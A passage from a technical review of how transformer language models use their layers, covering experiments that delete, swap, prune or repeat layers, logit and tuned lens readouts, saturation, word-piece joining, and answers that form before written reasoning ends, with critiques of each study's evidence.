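A peak in dimension can coexist with a fall in entropy. The two are usually measured on different sets of states, since prompt entropy compares tokens within one text and the dimension studies compare last tokens across texts, but both can happen in the same set. Suppose 10,000 states vary evenly in 20 directions with a typical length of 1. Adding the same component of length 30 to every state, at right angles to that variation, leaves the distances between states unchanged, so the intrinsic dimension is still 20. The entropy, however,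 falls from 4.3 bits to about 0.02. Centring the states by subtracting their mean would restore the entropy, so computing both measures on the same centred last-token states would show whether the model compresses its inputs at the layers where their dimension peaks.

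## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated?

A similarity profile can suggest that layers 5 and 25 of a model do different work. Changing the network can show whether that difference matters for the output, which the profile alone can't. If a boundary separates two kinds of processing, then the effect of removing, moving or repeating a layer should depend on which side of the boundary the layer is on.

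Tests that remove or move layers are easy to misread. Removing a layer may do no harm because other layers compute the same thing. Suppose layers 12 and 13 each add the same evidence for an answer, and one copy is enough. Removing either layer changes nothing, so a test of one layer at a time would suggest that neither matters, although removing both would lose the answer. When moving a layer does harm, the cause may be that its new input is unlike anything it received in training. In that case, the damage is little evidence of what the layer computes.

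### Deleting one layer or swapping two

Lad and colleagues tried deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones throughout four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which have between 12 and 48 layers. They deleted a layer by passing its input straight to the next one, and swapped two neighbours by running the later layer first. They then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on text from the Pile.

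Models with layers deleted or swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without any retraining, except when the changes were at either end of the model. Deleting or swapping the first layer left the model with a nearly uniform probability distribution over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Models with more layers were more robust, partly because deleting one layer removes 8% of the layers in a 12-layer model but only 2% in a 48-layer one.

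In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some layers commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Small updates could produce the same result. Let $f$ and $g$ be the updates of two neighbouring layers, and $x$ the state that enters the first:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normal order:} \quad & x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \\
\text{swapped:} \quad & x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) \\
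f \text{ deleted:} \quad & x + g(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Deleting a layer removes its entire update, $f(x)$. Swapping two layers keeps both updates and changes each one only as far as it depends on the other. Suppose each update is a tenth as long as $x$, and a 10% change in a layer's input changes its update by 10%. Deletion then moves the result by about 10% of the length of $x$, while a swap moves it by at most about 2%. Swapping two layers could therefore have little effect even if their functions are quite different.

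Deleting a layer also removes anything the layer adds equally to every input, such as the massive activations that LLaMA2-7B needs as constants. A model that breaks when it loses an early layer may therefore be missing a constant rather than information about the text. Replacing the layer's output with its average across inputs would distinguish these cases. Lad and colleagues used plain deletion because it was easier to compare with swapping.

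### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements, some of them on three additional models from Microsoft's Phi family, and propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | The model breaks without its first layer, and early attention favours the previous five tokens |
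| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text | Earlier probing and patching studies, and little progress towards the final prediction under the logit lens |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and feed-forward outputs are longest |

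For the first stage, they looked for attention heads that join tokens into words. They compared 16-token sequences that ended in a four-token word with sequences that did not. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one head made the last token of such a word attend most strongly to the word's first token, a pattern that was absent from the other sequences. This shows that some joining happens early, but it doesn't show where the joining stops.

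The third stage depends on how one identifies a neuron that promotes tokens. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a few tokens much more than the rest, and suppression neurons lower the scores of a few much more than the rest. Prediction neurons become common at about the depth where the logit lens output starts to approach the model's final prediction. However, both measurements use the unembedding, so they are not independent. Neurons whose output weights align with vocabulary directions will tend to make the hidden state easier to decode with the lens.

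One test of whether prediction neurons work as an ensemble used small classifiers trained to tell from neuron activity whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers using groups of neurons did better than those using any single neuron, so the neurons carry partly different information. Classifiers using groups of prediction neurons also beat the model's own average accuracy, but that comparison is uneven because a classifier only makes a yes-or-no decision, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

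Deleting and swapping layers mainly distinguishes the first and last layers from those in between. The evidence for a border between the second and third stages, halfway through the network, comes from the lens and the neuron counts instead. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy. They also warn that the stages are averages over many tokens, and that particular kinds of token may behave differently.

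### How many layers can a model lose?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks and used similarity to choose them. For a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angular distance between the state that enters the block and the state that leaves it, at the last token of each text. They did this for every possible starting layer and deleted the block with the smallest distance:

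$$\ell^*(n) = \arg\min_{\ell} \; d(h_\ell, \, h_{\ell+n})$$

If a block barely changes the direction of the state, removing it should leave the next layer with roughly its usual input. Some runs also included "healing", which meant fine-tuning a small number of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

In seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as the block of removed layers grew, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

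| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen family | about 20% |

Gromov and colleagues call this collapse a phase transition. It depends on how many layers are removed, not on reaching a certain depth, so it doesn't show where a boundary lies inside the network.

Part of the abruptness comes from how MMLU counts answers. It takes the highest-scoring letter as the model's choice, so if the correct letter's lead shrinks steadily as layers are removed, accuracy stays the same until the lead is almost gone and then drops quickly. The healed models fit this explanation, since their next-token loss (the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) rose slowly and smoothly through the point of collapse. But in the unhealed models the loss jumped at about the same point, so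 MMLU's scoring can't explain all of the abruptness.

Similarity only imperfectly predicted which layers could be removed. In most of the models, the most similar states were in the deeper layers, where the growing length of the residual stream also makes the angles between states small. The Qwen models also had groups of similar states in their early layers, and they tolerated the least removal. Gromov and colleagues think these two facts are related. If so, a block can be necessary even if it barely changes the direction of the state.

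In a second experiment, Gromov and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar input directly by ignoring similarity and removing the deepest layers, except the last one. Without healing, accuracy fell rapidly towards chance even when they removed only a small share of the layers. After healing, the results nearly matched those of the similarity method. Much of the initial damage therefore came from giving the last layer input unlike what it received in training, and a short round of fine-tuning could repair that damage.

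This result limits what one can claim about the late boundary. Wendler and colleagues placed the output space of Llama-2 70B in layers 71 to 80. Removing 40% of that model's layers by the simple rule takes out all of these except layer 80, yet the healed model still answered MMLU questions about as well as before. But fine-tuning may have taught the remaining layers to prepare the output themselves, and MMLU answers are only a single letter. The result therefore does not show that the removed layers did nothing in the original model.

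### Why reasoning tasks suffer first

By contrast, removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers might be needed either for reasoning or whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test which, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat at first, which favours the reasoning explanation.

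The test is less decisive than it looks. A GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is exactly right, so small errors add up. A chain of 100 tokens is entirely right 90% of the time if each token has a 99.9% chance of being right, but only 61% of the time if that chance falls to 99.5%. On MMLU, a flawed chain can still end at the correct one of four letters. The model was also much weaker to begin with when it wrote out a chain on MMLU, scoring about 43% compared with 69% when it answered directly. HellaSwag involves no long calculation, and its scores fell along with the model's general ability to predict text.

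The results suggest that the deeper layers improve predictions, but the benefit depends on the task. Removing these layers barely changes scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, while scores on maths problems fall immediately. It remains unclear whether the deeper layers contribute "reasoning" or just greater precision.

### Attention and feed-forward networks differ

Deleting a whole layer removes both its attention layer and its feed-forward network, which are not equally dispensable. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026) reports that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B's attention layers reduced its performance by only 1.8% and made it 43.4% faster. Removing feed-forward networks instead severely damaged the model's ability to tell tokens apart. A boundary found by deleting whole layers could therefore reflect where the feed-forward networks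 matter, even if attention changes at another depth.

The same work found redundant attention layers in models with random weights. One reason it gives is that attention outputs are small compared with the residual stream. The architecture can therefore make a layer harmless to remove, just as it can make two layers similar, so the random-weight control is useful for interventions too.

Another proposed cause is a change in the attention pattern. *When Attention Collapses* reports that attention matrices in the deeper layers of many models come close to rank one, meaning that their rows are nearly multiples of one another. Each row holds one token's attention weights and sums to 1, so in an exactly rank-one matrix all the rows would be identical. Because the first token can attend only to itself, every later token would also have to put all its attention on the first token, which is an extreme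 attention sink. Such a layer moves almost no information between tokens, so removing its attention should reduce performance only slightly.

### What depends on an earlier layer?

Deletion experiments usually look only at the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues also measured how a missing layer changes the work of the layers after it. They skipped one layer $s$ of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, let the disturbance spread, and compared each later layer's update $\bar{u}_l$ with its usual update $u_l$:

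$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } l = \frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes exactly what it did before, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the update itself. The highest value over all tokens and prompts was kept, since some layers might matter only in rare cases, but this means a single unusual token can determine the result.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of many later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it. The second-half layers were still about as important for the model's output. They seem to contribute to the prediction separately rather than build on one another, which is close to what Lad and colleagues mean by ensembling.

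This boundary lies near the middle of the network, at the depth where the relative length of the updates drops. Removing a shorter update disturbs the input to later layers less, so the reduced influence of the second half, though real, isn't independent evidence of a change in function.

To isolate a layer's effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the change at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

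In any model of this kind, trained or not, a layer's influence on later tokens must fall to zero by the last layer, because its output at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above. But the architecture doesn't require most of the decline to happen halfway through, when 40 layers of attention remain. The midway decline is therefore the best evidence from interventions for a boundary in the middle of the network, although it comes from ten maths problems.

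It also helps explain the pruning results. In a fixed text, the second half of the network hardly affects later positions. But when the model writes its own text, each token it chooses becomes part of the next input, so a small loss of precision in the later layers can spoil a long calculation.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. If a model did the first step of a two-step problem in early layers and the second in later ones, the numbers needed for the second step should keep affecting the answer until a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's hidden state with an average state, layer by layer, and recorded how much the answer changed. For a simple sum, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, whichever step it belonged to. The pattern was less clear for a question that chained two facts. In larger sets of questions,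 the average depth of the influential layers did not increase with the difficulty of the maths or the number of facts to combine.

These results are evidence against the idea that the boundary moves depending on the problem. They don't show that the model performs all the steps at the same layer, because a model may use shortcuts that skip the intermediate steps.

Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of one Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that deeper models spread the same work over more layers. This seems to conflict with the finding by Lombardo and colleagues that the late stretch of Qwen2.5 spans roughly the same number of layers in shallower and deeper models. But the best match may not be precise enough to rule out a late stretch of fixed length, because neighbouring states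 are so alike that a linear map may predict several of them almost equally well.

### Repeating a block of layers

Removing layers shows which ones a model can do without, while repeating them tests whether a second pass improves the result without changing the weights. In the notation for these experiments, the block (24, 35) means that the model runs up to layer 34, returns to layer 24 and then continues to the end, so it runs layers 24 to 34 twice.

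In the first experiments, on Qwen2-72B, repeating a block of middle layers helped, but repeating a single layer almost never did. A model built by repeating such a block topped a public leaderboard, even though the block was chosen without using the leaderboard's tests. These results led to the idea that middle layers form circuits that work only as a whole.

A later search covered the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. It used two 16-question probes, one on arithmetic and one that tested emotional intelligence by asking the model to judge social situations. Among single blocks, repeating layers 24 to 34 gave the best total, raising the arithmetic score by 0.12 and the emotional intelligence score by 0.09. The arithmetic score rose from 0.876 to about 0.997, close to the maximum.

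With so few questions and so many versions to choose from, the winner is likely to owe some of its lead to luck. The search also tried 448 ways of repeating a single layer and 3,024 combinations of blocks. A statistical model then ranked two million further candidates, of which 100 went through the actual test. The best 397 versions faced a second test, with 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios. Four of them offered the best trade-off between size and score:

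| Repeated layers | Added layers | Maths gain | Emotional-intelligence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The last version had the highest total of all, 0.129. The version with layers 24 to 34 had gained 0.21 on the small probes. Its rank implies that it was among the 397, and if so, it lost more than a third of that gain. The emotional-intelligence gains held up much better than the maths gains.

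The second test's estimates are also biased, because the same scores were used to pick the best versions. The best of 397 independent scores is typically about three standard deviations above average. If chance variation in the maths score had a standard deviation of 0.01, the luckiest version would gain about 0.03 even if repetition had no effect. The true inflation is probably smaller, because versions of one model make many of the same errors, but a maths gain of 0.028 still needs to be confirmed on new questions.

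The table also weakens the idea that a circuit has to run as a whole. Repeating layer 33 alone produced 94% of the largest emotional-intelligence gain, and repeating seven more layers added very little.

### Do useful repeats coincide with the stable middle?

Repeating a block should at least be safe where similarity is high. If the block adds a small update to the state, the second pass starts from almost the same input and adds almost the same update again. This doubles the total update and roughly quadruples the loss of cosine similarity, so a block that lowers the cosine to 0.98 in one pass would lower it to about 0.92 in two. The later layers still receive a state fairly similar to the one they normally receive. This does not explain why the second pass should improve an answer.

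The blocks in the four best versions all lie within layers 10 to 45 of Qwen3.5-27B, where sentences in different languages group by topic. But those layers make up more than half of the model, so an eight-layer block placed at random would fall inside them 51% of the time. The four blocks also overlap, since all of them contain layer 33, so they count as a single success.

The results for repeating layer 10 fit the claim less well. Running that layer three times gave the best maths result of any single-layer repeat on the small probes, a gain of 0.077, and hardly changed the emotional intelligence score. Layer 10 is at the estimated start of the shared stretch, and that estimate could easily be off by a layer or two, so the result could count for or against the claim. It is also based on only 16 maths questions.

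A more direct comparison overlays a map of the maths gains from repeating blocks of layers on the CKA clustering of Qwen3.6-27B, in which layers 19 to 49 form the middle group. Of the 25 blocks with the largest gains, 13 lie entirely inside that group. This is presented as evidence that similarity alone can predict which layers are worth repeating.

Chance alone could put nearly as many of the 25 best blocks in the middle group, layers 19 to 49, as the 13 found there. The examples among the best 25 are at most 16 layers long, and 42% of all possible blocks up to that length lie within the middle group, so one would expect 10 or 11 there. Counting blocks of every length lowers the share to 24%, or about 6 of the 25, but only because long blocks rarely fit into the middle group. Many of the best blocks also overlap heavily, so the difference between 11 and 13 is even weaker evidence. Ten of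 the other blocks start between layers 5 and 10 and end between layers 15 and 20. They lie in the early layers or cross the early boundary, where the theory behind the overlay does not predict a benefit.

The two maps may not describe the same model. The overlay labels both as Qwen3.6-27B, but the published repetition results are for Qwen3.5-27B. The maximum gain also differs, at 4.91% in the overlay and 0.12 in the published search. Both models have 64 layers, so a mix-up would not be visible in the plot.

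In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated only the attention part of a layer in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested the models on ten tasks from BigBench, a collection of varied language tests. Repeating one layer this way in the first tenth of the network raised the score by 8.8% on average. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating later layers tended to lower the score.

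The 8.8% is relative to the original score, so a score of 0.30 would rise to about 0.33. Some of the tasks were also very small, and one had only 39 questions. Still, Eyal and colleagues found similar average gains from repeating the first attention layer in two larger models, 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then added a small trainable module that mixes the output of the original layer with that of its copy. After fine-tuning on question answering, the module used the copy's output almost exclusively when the repeated layer was an early one, and much less when the repeated layer was deep. Repeating early layers therefore also helped with different tasks and some training.

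This need not conflict with the damage that Lad and colleagues caused by deleting or swapping the first layer, because those changes are quite different. Deleting the layer removes what it adds to the input of every later layer, and swapping it gives the second layer a raw embedding as input. Repeating the attention part leaves everything in place and mixes in more context from the surrounding words.

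The disagreement with the Qwen3.5-27B search is harder to resolve. In that search, whole layers ran twice, and the gains dropped off towards both ends of the network. Eyal and colleagues repeated only attention, mostly in far smaller models and on other tasks. Any of these differences could change which layer benefits most from repetition, so a benefit from a second pass doesn't reliably show that a layer belongs to the stable middle.

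A better test would first use the similarity between layers to locate the boundaries. It would then repeat a block of fixed length at every starting layer of the same model, once with whole layers and once with attention only, and score the results on new questions. If a boundary matters for repetition, the gain should change at that depth, not just be higher somewhere in the middle than at the ends.

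## At which layer is the answer present, and what do later layers add?

Removing or repeating layers shows which ones affect the output, but it doesn't show how early the model has its answer. "Having the answer" can mean at least four things:

- A probe trained on the hidden states can decode it.
- It has the highest score in a lens readout.
- Changing the hidden state that carries it changes the output.
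- It keeps the highest score in every later layer.

### One question, four tests

Suppose a 32-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The layer numbers in this table are invented, but a single run could produce all of them.

| Test | Token position | Layers where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A probe decodes "Paris" | "France" | From 10 |
| A probe decodes "Paris" | Last token | From 17 |
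| "Paris" has the highest score in a lens | Last token | 23 and 24, then from 27 |
| A state from the same prompt about Italy changes the answer to "Rome" | "France" | Up to 16 |
| A state from the same prompt about Italy changes the answer to "Rome" | Last token | From 18 |
| "Paris" keeps the highest score | Last token | From 27 |

Depending on the test, the answer is present from layer 10, 17, 18, 23 or 27.

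A linear probe can mislead because it might learn the answers during its own training instead of reading them from the model. There are about 200 countries, and a probe on 4,096 coordinates can usually learn any assignment of capitals to that many hidden states. It could therefore map the hidden state for "France" to "Paris" even if the model had not yet retrieved the capital. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training would reveal this. Even if a layer does contain the answer, the model may not use it.

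Replacing a hidden state tests whether the model uses the information in it, but the result depends on the token position. Replacing the last token's state at the last layer always changes the output, because the output depends only on that state. The informative results are the first layer at which replacing the last token's state changes the output and the last layer at which replacing an earlier token's state does.

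*Represented but misread* (2026) shows that hidden states at an earlier position can stop affecting the answer within a few layers. The study asked two versions of OLMo 2, before and after fine-tuning, whether statements were true. The fine-tuned model's truth-judgement score was normally 3.09. Replacing its hidden states for the statement with the original model's lowered the score to 1.38 at layer 12, 1.75 at layer 14 and 2.92 at layer 16, and had no effect at higher layers. By then the information had moved to the answer cue and the final position. A researcher who changed only the statement's states at layer 20 could wrongly conclude that the model does not use them.

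### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one:

$$p_l^{\text{logit}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this often gives gibberish in early layers, where the states may hold information in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first applies a learned correction for each layer:

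$$p_l^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_l^{\text{tuned}})$, which is zero when the lens gives exactly the model's final probabilities.

The logit lens and the tuned lens can first show an answer at different layers. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris" and "Lyon", with unembedding rows $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and ignore the normalisation. At layer 20 the state is $(3, 0)$ whenever the answer is "Paris" and $(-3, 0)$ whenever it is "Lyon". The logit lens scores both words 0, so each has a probability of 50%. If layer 21 adds $(0, 3)$ to the "Paris" state, the scores become 3 and −3, and the probability of "Paris" jumps to 99.8%, even though the state already determined the answer at layer 20. A tuned lens can learn to read the first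 coordinate and would give "Paris" 99.8% at both layers.

A late jump in the logit lens may therefore mean that a layer is copying an answer that was already present into directions that the unembedding reads. This fits the hit rates from Lombardo and colleagues, which rose steadily across layers with a learned lens but stayed low until the late layers without one.

The tuned lens can err in the other direction and place an answer at too early a layer. It is trained to match the final output, so it may do some of the later layers' calculation itself when that calculation is simple enough for a linear correction to replace.

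The tuned lens also produces plausible guesses from states that contain no useful information. If it had to give the same prediction for every text, its best choice would be the average of the model's final probabilities, which favours common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common tokens dominated the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. With the logit lens, most top predictions were outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because the rest of the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. So whether a model seems to start by guessing common words depends on the lens.

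### When the top token stops changing

Let $g(h_l)$ be the token with the highest score when the unembedding reads layer $l$. The saturation layer is the first layer from which this token stays the same until the end:

$$g(h_{\ell-1}) \neq g(h_\ell) = g(h_{\ell+1}) = \dots = g(h_L)$$

Jiang and colleagues credit Geva and colleagues with discovering saturation events. Every input has a saturation layer, even if it is the last one, so the interesting cases are those where it comes early. The definition does not require the final token to be correct.

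Jiang and colleagues argue that saturation follows from rising similarity to the last layer. They assume neural collapse, a pattern found in trained classifiers. In this pattern, all inputs with the same answer have nearly the same final state, the states for different answers are as far apart as possible, and each answer's unembedding row points in the same direction as its final state. Similarity to the final state is then the same as similarity to the row for "Paris", so they conclude that the probability of "Paris" must rise whenever this similarity rises.

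A layer can make the state more similar to the final state while making the answer less probable. Suppose three tokens have the unembedding rows $(1, 0, 0)$, $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0)$ and $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0)$, and the final state points along the first row, which belongs to "Paris". If one layer moves the state from $(2, 0, 3.46)$ to $(2.4, 3.2, 0)$, its cosine with the final state rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But the state has also moved towards the second row, so the probability of "Paris" falls from 91% to 70%.

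Their other assumption, that states move along a straight line, explains saturation without neural collapse. Without normalisation, the lead of "Paris" over any rival is a linear function of the state, so it changes by the same amount at every layer if the state moves along a straight path in equal steps. If "Paris" leads at layer 20 and at the last layer, it must therefore lead at every layer in between.

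Neither assumption fits language models well. The straight path doesn't match their similarity profiles, as noted earlier. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) reports that language models move only partway towards neural collapse. Full collapse is impossible in many of them because $K$ equally separated directions require at least $K-1$ coordinates. Llama-2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 coordinates. Many texts also have several reasonable next words, so not every final state can gather around a single answer.

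Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that training affects the layer at which an answer becomes readable. They trained a 12-layer image classifier with a loss at every layer, weighted towards the later ones. On CIFAR-10, the shared final classifier reached nearly full training accuracy at about layer 7, compared with layer 12 after ordinary training. The ordinary model may have computed the answer just as early without making it readable, or the new training may have moved the computation to earlier layers. The accuracy curves are consistent with both explanations.

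Saturation also does not measure confidence. If the scores of three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67%. If later layers double all the scores, that probability rises to 87% but the top token stays the same. Layers after the saturation layer can therefore greatly change the model's output probabilities.

### Joining word pieces

If the tokenizer splits a word, the model usually has to join the pieces before it can look up a fact about the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured where this joining happens. They artificially split English words that are normally single tokens, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". They then used cosine similarity to compare the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word near the end of the network.

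In Llama 2 7B, splitting a word left the most likely next token unchanged 78% of the time among the top fifth of splits by similarity, compared with 24% among the bottom fifth. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word.

To find the responsible components, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a piece. For example, "po" + "or" works but "err" + "or" doesn't. They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings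 in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

This effect seems to be specific to joining the pieces of a split word. In a control with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

Longer words took more layers. Closing 80% of the gap took the state after layer 2 (counting from 0) for words split in two, and after layer 6 for words split into six pieces. All twelve models in the study went through the same two steps within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the relative positions of tokens, needed one to five layers, compared with five to ten for models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative positions make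 it easier to attend to the previous piece, but they haven't tested this.

The range includes the average early boundary that Lombardo and colleagues found, at about 20% of the depth. Joining the pieces of split words could help produce that boundary, but the range is too wide for the overlap to be strong evidence. The method also can't test words that the tokenizer always splits, since they have no intact version to compare with. These include many names and technical terms, which factual questions often depend on.

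### Rules, recall and reasoning in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for layers that represent an abstract rule independently of the words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. They gave models two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. They then trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, and tested it on examples containing none of the training words.

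The probe was most accurate in the middle layers, where a similar probe for the last visible word did worse. This supports the idea that the updates there contain information about the pattern independent of particular words. But the three-word start narrows the six patterns to two. If it reads AAB, for example, the pattern must be AABA or AABB. A probe that recognised only the start would therefore be right 50% of the time, far above chance (17%). Only accuracy above 50% shows that the update contains information from the two complete examples, but the paper plots its results as curves without stating the values.

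Zhang and colleagues skipped layers and measured how much the updates of later layers changed, as Csordás and colleagues had done. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes, even when the model skipped a layer only while processing the prompt.

In their most direct test, they removed attention heads from five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by how the sizes of their outputs varied together as the model answered ten maths problems. "Composition" heads carried information that was available only from pairs of heads together, while "preservation" heads carried information shared with other heads. Accuracy on GSM8K fell fastest when they removed the composition heads first, and generally suffered least when they removed the preservation heads first.

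This is causal evidence that the ranking picks out important heads. It's weaker evidence about reasoning, because there was no comparison task without reasoning, and the same heads might matter for any text. Composition heads were also most common in the middle layers, so the test can't separate the effect of a head's type from the effect of its depth. Comparing the two types within the same layers would help separate them.

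Zhang and colleagues also found that the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states decreased in the middle layers, where Emily Cheng and colleagues found a peak. Cheng and colleagues used thousands of unrelated excerpts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used at most 1,500 states from 50 written answers, so many of a state's nearest neighbours could have come from the same answer.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, did include a comparison task. They used 30 prompts that required recalling a fact and 30 that required reasoning, including puzzles about unfamiliar languages. They identified layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of prompt, disabled them and measured accuracy:

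| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Each intervention mostly harmed one task, which is better evidence for separate components than a single drop in accuracy would be. But with 30 prompts per task, a drop of 15 percentage points is only four or five questions. Some of the "reasoning" prompts were also easy to answer by copying. For example, one prompt contains the statements that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about which continent Paris is in.

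Zhang and colleagues place abstract reasoning in the middle layers, while Fartale and colleagues associate early layers with recall and layers 17 to 27 of a 28-layer model with reasoning. However, in Fartale and colleagues' own cross-validation, only three layers consistently favoured reasoning (1, 2 and 18), while 15 favoured recall, including layers 17, 19 and 25. These results don't support a link between late layers and reasoning. They also claim in the abstract that the pattern is consistent across three model families, but they experimented only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

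The evidence for the middle layers is therefore somewhat better, though it covers only maths and word patterns. Fartale and colleagues' results are more useful as evidence that recall and reasoning depend on partly different components, which may be at the same depths.

### Answers that form before the written reasoning ends

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this text the model needs by cutting it off after a fraction $r$ of its sentences and asking for the answer immediately. The models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

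Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy at each cut and $g(r)$ the share of correct answers that already appeared in the remaining text. Their latent reasoning score counts only correct answers that the model had not yet written:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\, dr$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model in English, the score was 0.38 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, but only 0.03 on problems from AIME, a much harder competition. Part of the fall simply reflects lower accuracy, since the score can't exceed the average accuracy over all cuts. Dividing one by the other gives the share of correct answers that came before the model wrote them:

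| Model and test (English) | Average accuracy | Latent score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MGSM | 0.52 | 0.38 | 73% |
| 7B, AIME | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 32B, MGSM | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| 32B, AIME | 0.18 | 0.06 | 33% |

Early answers are therefore rarer on the harder problems even after adjusting for accuracy, but their share falls by a little more than half, not by the factor of about ten that one might infer from the scores.

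A correct early answer doesn't mean the model solved the whole problem internally. If the text already says "24 apples on Monday and 48 on Tuesday", only the addition remains, even though 72 has not appeared. Cutting off all the reasoning removes this help, and the first attempt was still right about 20% of the time on MGSM in English and some other widely used languages.

Memory explains some of those answers but probably not all of them. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. In English, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in 31% of cases, though the old answer remained correct for about 10% of the changed problems. When they reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the model solved 70%.

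A model can also score low because it writes the correct answer early in its reasoning. Nemotron-32B, another model built on Qwen2.5, scored only 0.11 on MGSM in English despite an average accuracy of 0.88. It often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its reasoning and then continued, so the answer no longer counted toward the score.

### Why long reasoning has no single answer layer

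A measurement of where the answer appears has to give both the token and the layer. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers 500 times. The answer may be impossible to decode at any layer for the first 300 tokens, then become decodable at layer 20 from token 301. Once the model has written the answer down, it may be available to attention at much earlier layers. An average over tokens might give layer 14, which matches none of these stages.

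The architecture also limits what the model can compute without writing. A layer's output reaches later tokens only through attention in higher layers, so results from late layers can return to early layers only through the tokens the model writes, each of which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass therefore needs written text, which may be why early answers are rarer on AIME.

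This also means a boundary between layers within one forward pass doesn't mark the end of the reasoning. The late layers may be computing a word such as "therefore" while the final answer is still hundreds of tokens away.

### Do late layers revise the answer?

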